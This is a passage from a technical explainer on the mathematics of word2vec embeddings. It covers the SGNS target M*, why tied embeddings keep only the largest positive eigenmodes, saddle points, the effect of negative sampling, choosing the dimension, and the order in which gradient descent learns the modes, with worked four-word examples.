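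The altered draw is also the only setting that breaks the symmetry, because it depends on the context word's frequency and not the centre word's. For the most common and rarest words in the Zipf vocabulary, swapping centre and context changes the factor tenfold, so the pair's two targets differ by log 10, or 2.3, in shifted PMI. A tied model can't reproduce that difference, because its table of inner products is always symmetric. To normalise the draw, the paper's appendix divides by the plain average of $P_j^{-1/4}$ over the vocabulary, but getting k random draws per true pair requires an average weighted by word frequency. In the Zipf vocabulary, the plain average gives a little under half the intended number of draws.

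The shrinking window multiplies only Ψ⁺ and keeps the symmetry. Its weight falls linearly with distance, so only the mean distance between two words matters. "Phase" and "transition" gain weight because they usually appear side by side, while "proved" and "derived" lose weight because verbs tend to be further apart. The 2025 appendix gives the weight as L minus the distance, which would exclude neighbours at distance L. The 2026 paper by Karkada and colleagues gives it as L + 1 minus the distance.

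The shrinking window does not even out the weights. In the 2025 experiments, Karkada and colleagues set both Ψ⁺ and Ψ⁻ to $1/(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)$ and then multiplied Ψ⁺ by the window factor, which strictly speaking makes $G_{ij}$ uneven again. The 2026 paper avoids this by building the window factor into $P_{ij}$ when counting the pairs.

### When the weights stay unequal

One kind of unequal weighting is still solvable. Suppose each word has its own non-negative weight $g_i$, and each pair's weight is the product $G_{ij} = g_ig_j$, so that the table of weights has rank one. With Γ as the diagonal matrix of the square roots $\sqrt{g_i}$, the loss is, apart from a constant,

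$$\frac14\,\big\lVert \Gamma\,(WW^\top - M^\star)\,\Gamma\big\rVert_F^2$$

This is an unweighted problem for the table ΓM*Γ. When the weights are positive, we can solve it by multiplying each entry of M* by $\sqrt{g_ig_j}$, finding the best low-rank fit, and dividing the same factors back out. Subsampling multiplies each weight by a product of one number per word, so weights of this form keep it and the problem stays solvable. The weights in plain SGNS are close to this form when most pairs are nearly independent, because $P_{ij} + kP_iP_j$ is then about $(1+k)P_iP_j$.

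No such trick exists for general weights. Gillis and Glineur (2010), in *Low-Rank Matrix Approximation with Weights or Missing Data is NP-hard*, proved that finding the best fit is NP-hard even for a single pattern (rank one) with all weights positive, and that guaranteeing an answer within a prescribed accuracy is also hard. Their proofs convert the maximum-edge biclique problem, which is known to be hard, into a low-rank fit. The biclique problem is to choose rows and columns in a grid of filled and empty cells so that they cross only at filled cells and cover as many of those as possible.

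NP-hardness describes the worst case, and gradient descent may still do well on the weights that English produces. But nobody has a formula for the solution it reaches unless the weights are equal or rank-one. Karkada and colleagues therefore restrict the rest of their theory to the constant-weight case, and justify this by how closely its predictions match trained word2vec models.

### The same expansion for a softmax loss

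Another group had already expanded a word2vec loss around zero, with a different result. Jaffe, Kluger and colleagues (2020), in *The Spectral Underpinning of word2vec*, started from skip-gram's original loss, known as a softmax loss, which normalises over the whole vocabulary. They assumed that all n words are equally frequent, and in the simplest case they gave each word a single number $w_i$. Training then maximises

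$$\sum_{i,j} P(j|i)\,w_iw_j - \sum_i \log\sum_j e^{w_iw_j}$$

where P(j|i) is the probability of finding word j near word i. To second order, the best w is a multiple of the leading eigenvector of the table with entries P(j|i) − 1/n. Completing the square as before, we find that the target for $w_iw_j$ is n times that entry. With equal word frequencies, this is r − 1.

The targets of the two losses have the same numerator, the excess, but different denominators. In SGNS, true and random pairs both contribute an x² term, so the denominator is the average of $P_{ij}$ and $P_iP_j$. In the softmax loss, only the normalising sum contributes one, so the denominator is $P_iP_j$ alone. The target is then proportional to r − 1 and grows without limit as r increases. Karkada and colleagues expand the loss of SimCLR, which learns image representations by contrasting altered copies of the same image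 with other images. Its x² term comes only from the random pairs, so its target is also proportional to r − 1.

Jaffe and colleagues proved that the expansion is accurate under the assumption that the entries of w are small, around $1/\sqrt{n}$. In their experiments, the length of w was comparable to $\sqrt{n}$, which makes a typical entry about 1. At that size, successive terms of the exponential series can be equally large, and the proof no longer applies. They also proved that, for fairly general tables, the length of w grows no faster than $\sqrt{n \log n}$.

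They tested the expansion by computing the maximiser of the full loss, the maximiser of the second-order loss and the leading eigenvector for each dataset. For 300 images of handwritten threes and fours, with pixel similarity in place of co-occurrence, the correlations among all three vectors were above 0.999. For 1,632 seismic recordings, the correlation between the maximiser of the full loss and the eigenvector was 0.89.

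The only test on text used the 1,000 most common words of *Alice in Wonderland* with a window of five words on each side, and it gave the lowest correlation, 0.77. The second-order solution matched the table's leading singular vector perfectly, so the discrepancy comes from the terms that the expansion drops. A correlation of 0.77 leaves about 40% of the variance unexplained, which is a lot for a theory meant to replace training. But this result comes from one short book, with one number per word, and the analysis relied on the false assumption that all words are equally common. Jaffe and colleagues also found good agreement for embeddings with several dimensions, but they tested these only on artificial clusters and images of digits. They leave open whether the nonlinear part that the expansion misses helps word2vec.

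### Correspondence analysis

Statisticians were decomposing the same excess counts decades before word2vec. Correspondence analysis is a method for studying how a table of counts departs from independence. It divides each excess by the square root of the expected value,

$$\frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\sqrt{P_iP_j}}$$

and applies a singular value decomposition. The sum of the squares of these entries is Pearson's chi-squared statistic divided by the total count. Qi, Bagheri and colleagues (2024), in *Correspondence Analysis and PMI-Based Word Embeddings*, point out that the procedure is equivalent to fitting r − 1 by least squares with weights $P_iP_j$. This is the solvable rank-one weighting, and for nearly independent words it agrees with the expanded SGNS loss at k = 1, because M* is then close to r − 1.

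Qi and colleagues connect the method to PMI through the approximation log(1 + x) ≈ x, which has a second-order error. In the example, r − 1 is 1 for a word with itself, 0.667 for snow–ski, −0.75 for snow–beach and −0.917 for snow–surf. M* is closer than r − 1 to the PMI in all four cases. The difference between r − 1 and M* is much greater for rare words. In Qi and colleagues' data, r − 1 sometimes exceeds 35,000, while M* would not exceed 2.

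These extremes distort correspondence analysis on raw counts. In a corpus of 17 million words from Wikipedia, the row for one rare word, "agave", accounts for 98% of the first dimension, which should capture the strongest pattern in the table. Qi and colleagues compared the methods on four word-similarity tests and three corpora. The average correlation with human ratings was 0.42 at best for correspondence analysis, 0.49 for SGNS and 0.52 for the decomposition of PPMI. Taking the fourth root of every count first raised the score for correspondence analysis to 0.53. The comparison somewhat favours the decompositions, because they could use from 2 to 10,000 dimensions while SGNS had between 200 and 600. Even with this advantage, correspondence analysis on raw counts scored below SGNS, and the advantage may explain part of the fourth-root version's narrow lead.

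A comparison by Qi and colleagues bears on the constant-weight condition. They fitted the same PMI table with equal weights and with weights $P_iP_j$, writing zero for pairs that never occur. On similarity, equal weights averaged 0.50 and frequency weights no more than 0.43. With frequency weights, the row for "the" accounted for over 30% of the third dimension in the Wikipedia corpus. These results contradict Salle and Villavicencio's view that frequent words should count for more because their statistics are more reliable. LexVec gained a lot from unequal weights, but on analogies rather than similarity, and its weights depend on how often each pair occurs, not on the product of the two word frequencies.

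## Selecting the modes: why a tied embedding keeps only the largest positive ones

With equal weights on all pairs, training a tied model brings the table of inner products $WW^\top$ as close as possible to M*, using a sum of at most d patterns. For the four invented words at k = 1, M* has these modes:

| Pattern | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| snow, ski against beach, surf | 4.06 |
| snow, beach against ski, surf | 0.66 |
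| snow, surf against ski, beach | −0.33 |
| all four words together | −1.73 |

As with the table of joint probabilities, the signed sum of the row for "snow" gives each eigenvalue. The first is 0.667 + 0.5 + 1.2 + 1.692 = 4.06. A model with d = 2 can represent only two of the four modes.

### Where the Eckart–Young theorem stops

Any symmetric table is a sum of its modes,

$$M^\star = \sum_{i=1}^{V} \lambda_i\, v_i v_i^\top$$

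where the patterns $v_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. For such a table, the Eckart–Young fit of rank d keeps the d eigenvalues that are largest in magnitude and sets the rest to zero, as *Tight Sampling Bounds for Eigenvalue Approximation* (2024) states. The squared error is then the sum of the squares of the dropped eigenvalues.

In the example with d = 2, this rule keeps 4.06 and −1.73, and the error is 0.66² + 0.33² = 0.54. But no tied model can produce that table. For any pattern v, $v^\top WW^\top v$ is the squared length of $W^\top v$, so it can't be negative. For the all-together pattern, it is proportional to the squared length of the sum of the four word vectors, which would have to be negative for the eigenvalue to be −1.73. $WW^\top$ is therefore always positive semidefinite, meaning that it is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues.

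Ignoring the signs of the eigenvalues can give seriously wrong word vectors. *A Generative Word Embedding Model and its Low Rank Positive Semidefinite Solution* (2015) constructs two PMI tables for three words. The tables have the same eigenvectors, but the eigenvalues are 3, 2 and 1 in the first and −3, 2 and 1 in the second. The PMI between the first two words is 0.8 in the first table and −1.6 in the second. Both tables have the singular values 3, 2 and 1, so keeping the top two gives the same word vectors for both. The vectors for the first two words then point in the same direction even for the second table, where the words occur together less often than chance. Keeping the two largest positive eigenvalues instead leaves the first table's vectors unchanged and makes the two words' vectors point in opposite directions for the second.

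If the target has no negative modes, the best unrestricted fit is itself positive semidefinite, so it is also the best fit among positive semidefinite tables (*Rank Is Not Capacity*, 2026).

Co-occurrence data never satisfy this condition exactly. If we draw two words independently, each with probability equal to its frequency, the average of r is $\sum P_iP_j r_{ij} = \sum P_{ij} = 1$. The curve 2(r − 1)/(r + 1) flattens as r grows, so its average is lower than its value at r = 1, which is 0, unless every ratio is 1. The average entry of M* is therefore negative, and in the example it is −0.43. This average equals $p^\top M^\star p$, where p is the list of word frequencies, and a positive semidefinite table can't give a negative value. So at k = 1, M* has at least one negative mode for every corpus in which some ratio differs from 1.

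### The trace argument

*An Augmented Lagrangian Method for Optimization Problems with Structured Geometric Constraints* (2021) contains a short proof of the theorem that tied models need. Separate the target into two parts, $M^\star = M^+ - M^-$, where $M^+$ contains the positive modes and $M^-$ contains the negative modes with their signs reversed. Neither part has a negative eigenvalue. Write B for $WW^\top$ and expand the squared error:

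$$\lVert M^\star - B\rVert_F^2 = \lVert M^+ - B\rVert_F^2 + \lVert M^-\rVert_F^2 + 2\,\mathrm{tr}(M^-B)$$

The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. There is no term combining $M^+$ with $M^-$ because their patterns are perpendicular. Let $c_a$ be column a of W, which has one number per word. Then

$$\mathrm{tr}(M^-B) = \sum_{a=1}^{d} c_a^\top M^- c_a \ \ge\ 0$$

since $M^-$ is positive semidefinite. The last term can therefore only add to the error, and the middle one doesn't depend on W. What remains is to bring B close to $M^+$. All of $M^+$'s eigenvalues are zero or positive, so the Eckart–Young theorem applies and tells us to keep the d largest. The resulting table contains no part of the negative modes, so its trace term is exactly zero and no other B can do better.

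The best tied fit therefore keeps the d largest eigenvalues of M* that are positive and sets the rest to zero. One set of vectors that achieves it has the columns

$$c_a = \sqrt{\max(\lambda_a, 0)}\; v_a, \qquad \lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_V$$

and the remaining error is the sum of the squares of all the other eigenvalues, including every negative one. The square root appears because the inner product multiplies two copies of the same vector. When Levy and colleagues scaled the patterns of an SVD by the square root, they chose it because it scored well on their tests. In a tied model it follows from the loss.

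Karkada and colleagues prove their 2025 theorem by citing Eckart–Young, assuming that the top d eigenvalues aren't negative. The proof is complete if "top" means largest in absolute value, but in the example the assumption then fails at d = 2, because the second eigenvalue is −1.73. If "top" means largest with the sign included, the assumption holds in the example, but the proof needs the trace argument as well as Eckart–Young. The theorem is correct under either reading.

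The argument also works for weights of the form $g_ig_j$, with ΓM*Γ in place of M*. If the weights are positive, they can change the modes and their order but not how many are available, because the two matrices have the same number of positive eigenvalues by Sylvester's law of inertia.

### The four words in two dimensions

With d = 2, the model keeps 4.06 and 0.66. Each pattern has entries of ±1/2 once scaled to length 1, so the coordinates are √4.06/2 = 1.01 and √0.66/2 = 0.41. "Snow" is at (1.01, 0.41), "ski" at (1.01, −0.41), "beach" at (−1.01, 0.41) and "surf" at (−1.01, −0.41). Their inner products compare with the target as follows:

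| Pair | M* | Tied fit, d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| a word with itself | 0.667 | 1.179 |
| snow–ski | 0.5 | 0.850 |
| snow–beach | −1.2 | −0.850 |
| snow–surf | −1.692 | −1.179 |

The order of the four pairs is right, but every value is too high by 0.35 or 0.51. The missing all-together mode would have lowered each entry by 0.43. The squared error over all sixteen cells is 0.33² + 1.73² = 3.08, nearly six times that of the unrestricted fit, and almost all of it comes from the missing mode.

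Adding a third dimension does not improve the fit, because the next eigenvalue is negative (−0.33). Setting the third column to a small multiple ε of the corresponding eigenvector would raise the error by about 0.65ε². The best third column is therefore all zeros, as are all later columns.

### Wrong selections are saddle points

The loss isn't convex, so gradient descent could in principle miss the best fit and get stuck with a worse selection of modes.

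Training can only stop where the gradient is zero. For the loss $\frac{g}{4}\lVert WW^\top - M^\star\rVert_F^2$, the gradient is $g\,(WW^\top - M^\star)W$, so W is stationary when

$$M^\star W = W\,(W^\top W)$$

Rotate the word vectors until the columns of W are perpendicular to each other, which leaves $WW^\top$ unchanged. $W^\top W$ is then diagonal, with the squared lengths of the columns on the diagonal, and the condition separates into one equation per column:

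$$M^\star c_a = \lVert c_a\rVert^2\, c_a$$

Each column is therefore either zero or an eigenmode scaled so that its squared length equals the eigenvalue. Squared lengths can't be negative, so a mode with a negative eigenvalue can't appear at any stationary point, including the best one.

Up to rotation, the example with d = 2 has four stationary points. The squared error is 19.99 with no modes, 19.56 with only places against sports, 3.52 with only winter against summer, and 3.08 with both. A real vocabulary has many more stationary points. With 1,000 distinct positive modes and d = 200, there are more than $10^{215}$ ways to select the modes.

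Every selection except the best one has a way down. Suppose a positive mode u is missing, with eigenvalue $\lambda_u$. If the model has an empty column, put a small multiple εu in it. The squared error changes by

$$(\lambda_u - \varepsilon^2)^2 - \lambda_u^2 = -2\lambda_u\varepsilon^2 + \varepsilon^4$$

which is negative for small ε. If all the columns are full, then a wrong selection must contain some weaker mode v, with $\lambda_v < \lambda_u$. Keep the length of that column fixed and turn it from v towards u by an angle θ. The squared error falls by

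$$2\lambda_v(\lambda_u - \lambda_v)\sin^2\theta$$

So a wrong selection is never a local minimum. If it contains at least one mode, it is a saddle point, because changing the length of that mode's column raises the error, while some other small changes lower it.

In the example with d = 1, the error is 19.56 when the column is stuck on places against sports. The error falls continuously as the column turns all the way to winter against summer, reaching 15.08, and then as it lengthens to its proper size, reaching 3.52.

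Research on low-rank factorisation established most of this for targets without negative modes. *From Symmetry to Geometry* (2020) shows that the stationary points are selections of eigenvectors, and that all selections except the leading ones are saddles. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (2017) concludes that every local minimum is global. Negative modes change only the point where all vectors are zero. *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) finds that this point is a local maximum for a single column and a target with only positive eigenvalues. For M* it is a saddle, because moving along a negative mode raises the error.

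For the simplified loss with equal weights, the saddle-point argument gives most of the guarantee that a convex loss would, because gradient descent with small steps from a random start almost never settles on a saddle. But the argument doesn't cover the full SGNS loss or general weights, and it doesn't limit how long descent can linger near a saddle. The fall in error is proportional to the gap $\lambda_u - \lambda_v$, so when the two eigenvalues are nearly equal, there is almost no slope to follow. *The Landscape of Matrix Factorization Revisited* (2020) finds the same dependence on gaps when there are two separate factors. The next section covers how fast each mode grows.

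### What subtracting log k does to the modes

Increasing the number of negative samples from 1 to k subtracts log k from every entry of the PMI table. This is the same as subtracting a constant table whose only mode with a non-zero eigenvalue is the all-ones pattern, with eigenvalue V log k.

In the example, the all-ones pattern is itself a mode of the PMI table, so going from k = 1 to k = 5 moves only that mode, from −2.67 to −2.67 − 4 × 1.609 = −9.10. The others stay at 5.08, 1.28 and −0.92. A tied least-squares fit to the shifted PMI table would keep the same two modes at the same strengths for either k, so the vectors would be the same. In their 2026 paper, Karkada and colleagues find the same behaviour in a model vocabulary where each word has a season and a set of yes-or-no attributes. Adding a constant to its PMI table changes only the eigenvalue of the all-ones mode.

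In real vocabularies, the all-ones pattern is usually not an exact mode, so the shift disturbs the others as well. There is still a strict limit on how much. Let $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_V$ be the eigenvalues before a positive constant is subtracted and $\mu_1 \ge \dots \ge \mu_V$ those afterwards. Then

$$\lambda_1 \ge \mu_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_V \ge \mu_V$$

Subtracting the constant cannot raise any eigenvalue. It also cannot lower any eigenvalue below the old value of the next one down, except the last, which has no lower limit. This property is called interlacing, and it means the subtraction can remove at most one positive mode, whatever the size of k.

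The shift lowers the trace, and therefore the sum of the eigenvalues, by V log k, which is about 16,100 for 10,000 words and k = 5. By interlacing, all the eigenvalues except the lowest can together fall by at most $\lambda_1 - \lambda_V$, so the lowest absorbs the rest. As the shift grows, the lowest mode approaches the all-ones pattern. The other modes are perpendicular to the lowest one, so the entries of each sum to nearly zero, and vectors built from these modes average close to zero. A large k therefore has much the same effect as centring the table before decomposing it.

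M* behaves differently, because its entries can't go below −2. At k = 5, the entries in the row for "snow" are −0.86, −1, −1.81 and −1.93, a range of 1.08 compared with 2.36 at k = 1. The contrasts between words shrink, and so do the modes that record them:

| Pattern | PMI, k = 1 | PMI − log 5 | M*, k = 1 | M*, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter against summer | 5.08 | 5.08 | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| places against sports | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
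| snow, surf against ski, beach | −0.92 | −0.92 | −0.33 | 0.02 |
| all together | −2.67 | −9.10 | −1.73 | −5.60 |

The vectors shrink from (±1.01, ±0.41) to (±0.69, ±0.26). The third mode becomes positive, which could not happen, by interlacing, if the change were a constant. When k is much larger than every ratio, M* is approximately −2 + 4r/k, so apart from the constant it has the modes of r, which are all positive in the example. At k = 5, a third dimension would therefore lower the squared error, but only by 0.0003.

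### Ties and rotations

If the eigenvalues $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_{d+1}$ are equal, the best fit isn't unique. The model can use either mode, or any mixture of the two, for its last dimension with the same error. The clipped PMI table of the four words had such a tie, with two modes at 1.20. Unrestricted fits can also have another kind of tie. *Best rank one approximation of real symmetric tensors can be chosen symmetric* (2011) shows that if the largest eigenvalue is exactly minus the smallest, some of the best rank-one fits to a symmetric table aren't symmetric. A tied model can't produce these fits, because its table is always symmetric and it can't use the negative mode.

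Exact ties are unlikely in counts from real text, but near-ties cause a similar problem. Suppose two modes have eigenvalues of 1.00 and 0.99, and sampling noise adds a coupling of 0.005 between them. The noise rotates the estimated modes 22.5 degrees away from the true ones. If the eigenvalues were 1.00 apart, the same noise would rotate them by only 0.3 degrees. The plane that two near-tied modes span is much more reliable than either mode alone, so a difference between two corpora in a single weak mode may mean very little.

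Even without ties, the embedding's coordinates are not unique, because $WUU^\top W^\top = WW^\top$ for any orthogonal matrix U (a rotation or reflection). If $\lambda_d$ is positive and larger than $\lambda_{d+1}$, the best solutions are exactly the rotated and reflected copies of one another. At d = 200, the rotation has 200 × 199/2 = 19,900 free angles.

Rotating the example's vectors by 45 degrees puts "snow" at (0.43, 1.00), "ski" at (1.00, 0.43), "beach" at (−1.00, −0.43) and "surf" at (−0.43, −1.00). The rotation preserves all lengths and inner products, but neither coordinate now matches a mode. A singular value decomposition of W still recovers both patterns and their strengths. The modes are therefore directions in the cloud of word vectors, and individual columns of a trained W have no special meaning.

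Yin and Shen (2018), in *On the Dimensionality of Word Embedding*, compare two embeddings by the Frobenius norm of the difference between their Gram matrices, which is zero when one embedding is a rotation of the other. Yin (2018), in *Understand Functionality and Dimensionality of Vector Embeddings*, illustrates the need for such a measure by running word2vec twice on the same text with the same settings. In two-dimensional plots, the second set of vectors looks like a rotated copy of the first. The plots use t-SNE, which tries to keep neighbours together but gives each plot an arbitrary orientation, so they show that the two runs have similar neighbourhoods but not whether the vectors themselves were rotated.

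### Choosing d

If M* is fixed, a larger d never makes the best fit worse. Each extra dimension removes the square of one more positive eigenvalue from the error until none are left. The solutions are also nested, so, as Karkada and colleagues note, one can compute the vectors once for a large d, with the modes as columns, and drop the last columns to get the vectors of any smaller model. This nesting relies on equal or rank-one weights. With general weights, the best 100-dimensional fit need not be part of the best 200-dimensional one.

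M* comes from a finite corpus, however, so its weaker modes are noisier. Yin and Shen treat the observed matrix as a clean matrix plus independent noise of equal variance in every cell, and ask which d brings the trained Gram matrix closest to the clean one. Their upper bound on the distance has three parts. The first comes from dropping real modes. It equals the square root of the sum of their squared eigenvalues, and it falls as d grows. The second comes from errors in the eigenvalues and, with square-root scaling, is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2Vd}$, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. The third comes from errors in the eigenvectors and is largest where eigenvalues are close together. The best d balances the first part against the other two.

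For skip-gram on Text8, a standard benchmark corpus, Yin and Shen predicted a best d of 129. They then trained models of many sizes and found the best results at 56 and 102 dimensions on two similarity tests and at 220 on analogies. They count this as agreement because the predicted distance changes little between 48 and 269 dimensions, where the extra distance above the minimum is at most 10% of that for a one-dimensional embedding. A prediction that allows so wide a range is hard to refute. It also assumes equal noise in every cell, which doesn't suit PMI because the entries for rare pairs are much less certain. The exact choice matters little in practice, since skip-gram kept 80 to 90% of its best performance even at 10,000 dimensions.

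Yin and Shen's method for estimating noise is also useful for M*. It splits the corpus into two random halves, computes the table for each, and takes the standard deviation of the difference between the two tables. Half of that value estimates σ for the full corpus. A symmetric table of pure noise has eigenvalues between about $-2\sigma\sqrt{V}$ and $2\sigma\sqrt{V}$, so with V = 10,000 and σ = 0.1, a mode with an eigenvalue below 20 could come from noise alone. Yin and Shen subtract $2\sigma\sqrt{V}$ from each observed singular value and treat any that fall below zero as absent. For a tied model, it makes sense to apply the same threshold to the positive eigenvalues and to be suspicious of dimensions whose eigenvalues fall below it.

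### 4,795 non-negative eigenvalues

For their 2025 experiments, Karkada and colleagues computed M* for the 10,000 most frequent words in 2 billion words of Wikipedia. They found 4,795 non-negative eigenvalues, so the other 5,205 are negative. They argue that a model with d = 200 lacks the capacity to fit the negative modes anyway, so restricting it to positive semidefinite tables "poses no problem".

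Unless a large number of eigenvalues are exactly zero, the count shows that M* has many more than 200 positive modes, so a tied model can fill all its dimensions. The trace argument shows that a tied model would leave out the negative modes even with 10,000 dimensions, so limited capacity isn't the reason it omits them.

The count also doesn't show that the negative modes are small. Half of the eigenvalues in the example are positive too, but the negative ones cause all of the error at d = 2, and one of them is the second largest in absolute value. A table of pure noise would have about 5,000 positive eigenvalues out of 10,000, so we can't even tell from a count of 4,795 whether M* contains any structure.

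Assylbekov and Takhanov (2019), in *Context Vectors are Reflections of Word Vectors in Half the Dimensions*, had already argued that PMI tables have about as many negative modes as positive ones. They assume that word vectors are random draws from a Gaussian distribution and that context vectors are a fixed rotation or reflection of them. From this they derive that the PMI entries are nearly independent with an average of zero, as in a random symmetric matrix, whose eigenvalues are spread evenly around zero. The derivation has a gap, because the off-diagonal entries would have the same average and variance if every context vector were identical to its word vector, and then there would be no negative modes. Their conclusion may still be right, but it needs support from measured spectra.

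Karkada and colleagues (2026) report that on Wikipedia, the eigenvalues of M* form a single peak near zero and are roughly symmetric around it, with about as many negative as positive. Many lie outside the central bulk, and they suggest that these carry meaning. If the symmetry were exact, a tied model would miss at least half of the table's sum of squares, whatever its size, compared with 15% in the example. But rough symmetry among all 10,000 eigenvalues is weak evidence of symmetry among the few hundred largest, which are the ones that matter at d = 200.

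The number of positive modes also depends on the diagonal, the least important part of the table for most purposes. Lowering every diagonal entry by a constant lowers every eigenvalue by the same constant and leaves the patterns and their order unchanged. In the example, changing the diagonal of M* from 0.667 to −2, as if no word ever appeared near itself, would leave only one positive mode, at 1.39. Since the Wikipedia eigenvalues are concentrated near zero, a modest change to the diagonal could move many of them across zero. The strongest modes would keep their ranks and weaken only slightly.

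It is more informative to compare the most negative eigenvalues with the 200th largest positive one. If 30 of the 200 eigenvalues largest in absolute value were negative, the tied model would replace their modes with the positive modes ranked 171 to 200, whereas a model with separate word and context vectors could keep the negative ones.

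## Predicting the order in which modes are learned

The best tied fit keeps the largest positive modes of M*. Gradient descent from a small initialisation learns the strongest of these modes first, and when each one appears depends almost entirely on its eigenvalue.

### One equation per mode

Karkada and colleagues set the clock of gradient flow so that

$$\frac{dW}{dt} = -\frac{1}{2g}\nabla\mathcal{L} = \tfrac12\,(M^\star - WW^\top)\,W$$

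One update with learning rate η then advances t by 2gη.

Suppose for now that the columns of W already line up with the modes, so that column a is $c_a = s_a v_a$. Multiplying this column by M* scales it by $\lambda_a$, and multiplying it by $WW^\top$ scales it by $s_a^2$. The flow therefore becomes

$$\frac{dc_a}{dt} = \tfrac12\,(\lambda_a - s_a^2)\,c_a$$

The column changes length but not direction, and the other columns have no effect on it. Its squared length s² is the strength of the mode in the model's table of inner products, and it obeys

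$$\frac{d(s^2)}{dt} = s^2(\lambda - s^2), \qquad s^2(t) = \frac{\lambda}{1 + (\lambda/s_0^2 - 1)\,e^{-\lambda t}}$$

where $s_0^2$ is the starting value. This is the logistic equation, which biologists use for a population that grows until it reaches the limit of its food supply. While s² is small it grows exponentially at rate λ, then it slows down and levels off at λ. If λ is negative, the right-hand side of the first equation is always negative and s² decays to zero. A small positive mode is halfway up its S-curve at about

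$$\tau = \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{\lambda}{s_0^2}$$

For the four invented words with $s_0^2 = 0.0001$, winter against summer (λ = 4.06) arrives at t = 2.6 and places against sports (λ = 0.66) at t = 13.3. With d = 2, training goes as follows:

| t | winter–summer, s² | places–sports, s² | squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 19.99 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.0004 | 17.57 |
| 3.5 | 3.95 | 0.001 | 3.53 |
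| 7 | 4.06 | 0.01 | 3.51 |
| 13.3 | 4.06 | 0.32 | 3.20 |
| 20 | 4.06 | 0.65 | 3.08 |

The long wait comes from the factorisation. If gradient flow adjusted a full table B directly, each mode would change at a rate proportional to its remaining error, so strong and weak modes would all get halfway to their targets at the same time. In the factorised model, the rate also contains a factor of s², so a mode that starts near zero hardly changes at first.

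Because the initial size appears inside a logarithm, it affects when a mode is learned much less than the eigenvalue does. Dividing $s_0^2$ by 100 delays the two learning times only to 3.7 and 20.3.

### Why small random vectors behave as if aligned

Real training starts from random vectors, which contain a little of every mode. While W is small, the term $WW^\top W$ is negligible because it is cubic in W, and the flow reduces to

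$$\frac{dW}{dt} \approx \tfrac12 M^\star W, \qquad W(t) \approx e^{M^\star t/2}\,W(0)$$

Each mode's contribution to the squared length now grows or shrinks by a factor of $e^{\lambda t}$. Suppose the four modes of the example start with equal contributions of 0.0001. By t = 1, the winter-against-summer mode accounts for 95% of the squared length instead of 25%, but the total is still only about 0.13% of its final value. The vectors have turned to the right direction before the loss has visibly changed, which Atanasov and colleagues called "silent alignment" in 2022. The time this takes depends on the gaps between eigenvalues, not on the vectors' initial length, so shorter initial vectors leave more time for alignment before the loss changes.

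That explains the first mode. To see why the second one doesn't end up in the same direction of the embedding space, write $q_j = W^\top v_j$ for the list of d numbers that says how much of mode j each column contains. The full flow gives

$$\frac{dq_j}{dt} = \tfrac12\,(\lambda_j - W^\top W)\,q_j$$

Once the first mode has grown, $W^\top W$ is about $\lambda_1$ along $q_1$ and almost zero in every other direction. The second mode then shrinks at rate $(\lambda_1 - \lambda_2)/2$ along $q_1$ but keeps growing at rate $\lambda_2/2$ in the other directions, so it fills a new dimension. After $d$ modes have grown, no empty direction is left, and all the weaker modes shrink. A narrow model therefore ends up with the top $d$ modes, provided they are all positive.

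By the same reasoning, the $s_0^2$ in the formula for τ should be the squared length of the part of $q_j$ perpendicular to the earlier modes. For random entries with variance σ², Simon, Knutins and colleagues (2023), in *On the Stepwise Nature of Self-Supervised Learning*, estimate this as σ²(d − j + 1), in a model of image learning with the same structure. Karkada and colleagues instead use the singular values of the starting matrix. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the squares of these are around 10,000σ², while the estimate for the first mode is 200σ². Using the larger number would predict the first mode's arrival too early by $\ln(50)/\lambda_1$, or about $3.9/\lambda_1$. This discrepancy becomes negligible relative to τ as σ goes to zero, the limit Karkada and colleagues study, but the smaller value is better for predicting a real training run.

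### How much of this is proved

Karkada and colleagues state that as σ goes to zero, the path from a random start approaches the aligned path with high probability, apart from a rotation of the vectors. Time is measured in units of the first mode's τ. To derive this, they split $W^\top V^\star$, where the columns of V* are the modes, into a rotation and a triangular matrix. They then drop the terms in the equation of motion that become small in the limit, solve what remains, and check that the dropped terms stay small. They conjecture that suitable bounds on those terms would turn this derivation into a proof, and leave that to future work.

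An exact solution from any start does exist. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, use a formula that Fukumizu published in 1998 for networks with two tables of weights. The tied model obeys an equation of the same form, so for any starting matrix $W_0$,

$$WW^\top = e^{tM^\star/2}\,W_0\Big(I + W_0^\top \!\int_0^t\! e^{uM^\star}du\; W_0\Big)^{-1} W_0^\top\, e^{tM^\star/2}$$

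Differentiating both sides confirms the equation for any d and any symmetric target, including one with negative modes. One can therefore compute the path from a particular random start without training. For the narrow tied model, there is still no general bound on how far that path deviates from the aligned one.

In *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow*, Min and Vidal (2025) prove such a bound for wide models. For each k, they give a time interval during which the model's table is within a chosen error of the best rank-k fit. For the aligned example with an allowed error of 0.1, their formula gives an interval from about t = 3.5 to t = 10.5 for the best one-mode fit, which agrees with the numbers above. The times in their paper are half as long because their flow moves twice as fast.

 

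The theorem requires distinct eigenvalues, a target without negative modes, and at least as many dimensions as words. A word embedding meets neither of the last two conditions, and Min and Vidal leave the case with fewer dimensions than words to future work.

Martin and colleagues cover narrow models, but with two tables and a special start in which one table is zero and the other has perpendicular columns of equal length. They also assume whitened inputs (uncorrelated, with equal variance), which play the same role as the constant-weight condition. In this setting, they prove that the directions align in a time that doesn't depend on the size of the initial values, while the strengths take a time proportional to the logarithm of the inverse of that size.

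### Steps in the loss, and why they blur

Each new mode lowers the squared error by λ². In the example, the first mode lowers it by 16.5 and the second by 0.43, with a plateau of about 3.5 between them. The plateau is one of the saddle points from the previous section, where the model has learned the strongest mode but not the next.

The steps are distinct only if one mode finishes rising before the next begins. A mode takes 4.4/λ to rise from 10% to 90% of its final strength. If the modes start at $s_0^2 = 0.0001$ and one has λ = 4.06, the next mode's rise will not overlap with it if the next eigenvalue is below about 62% of 4.06. If they start at $10^{-12}$, 85% is enough.

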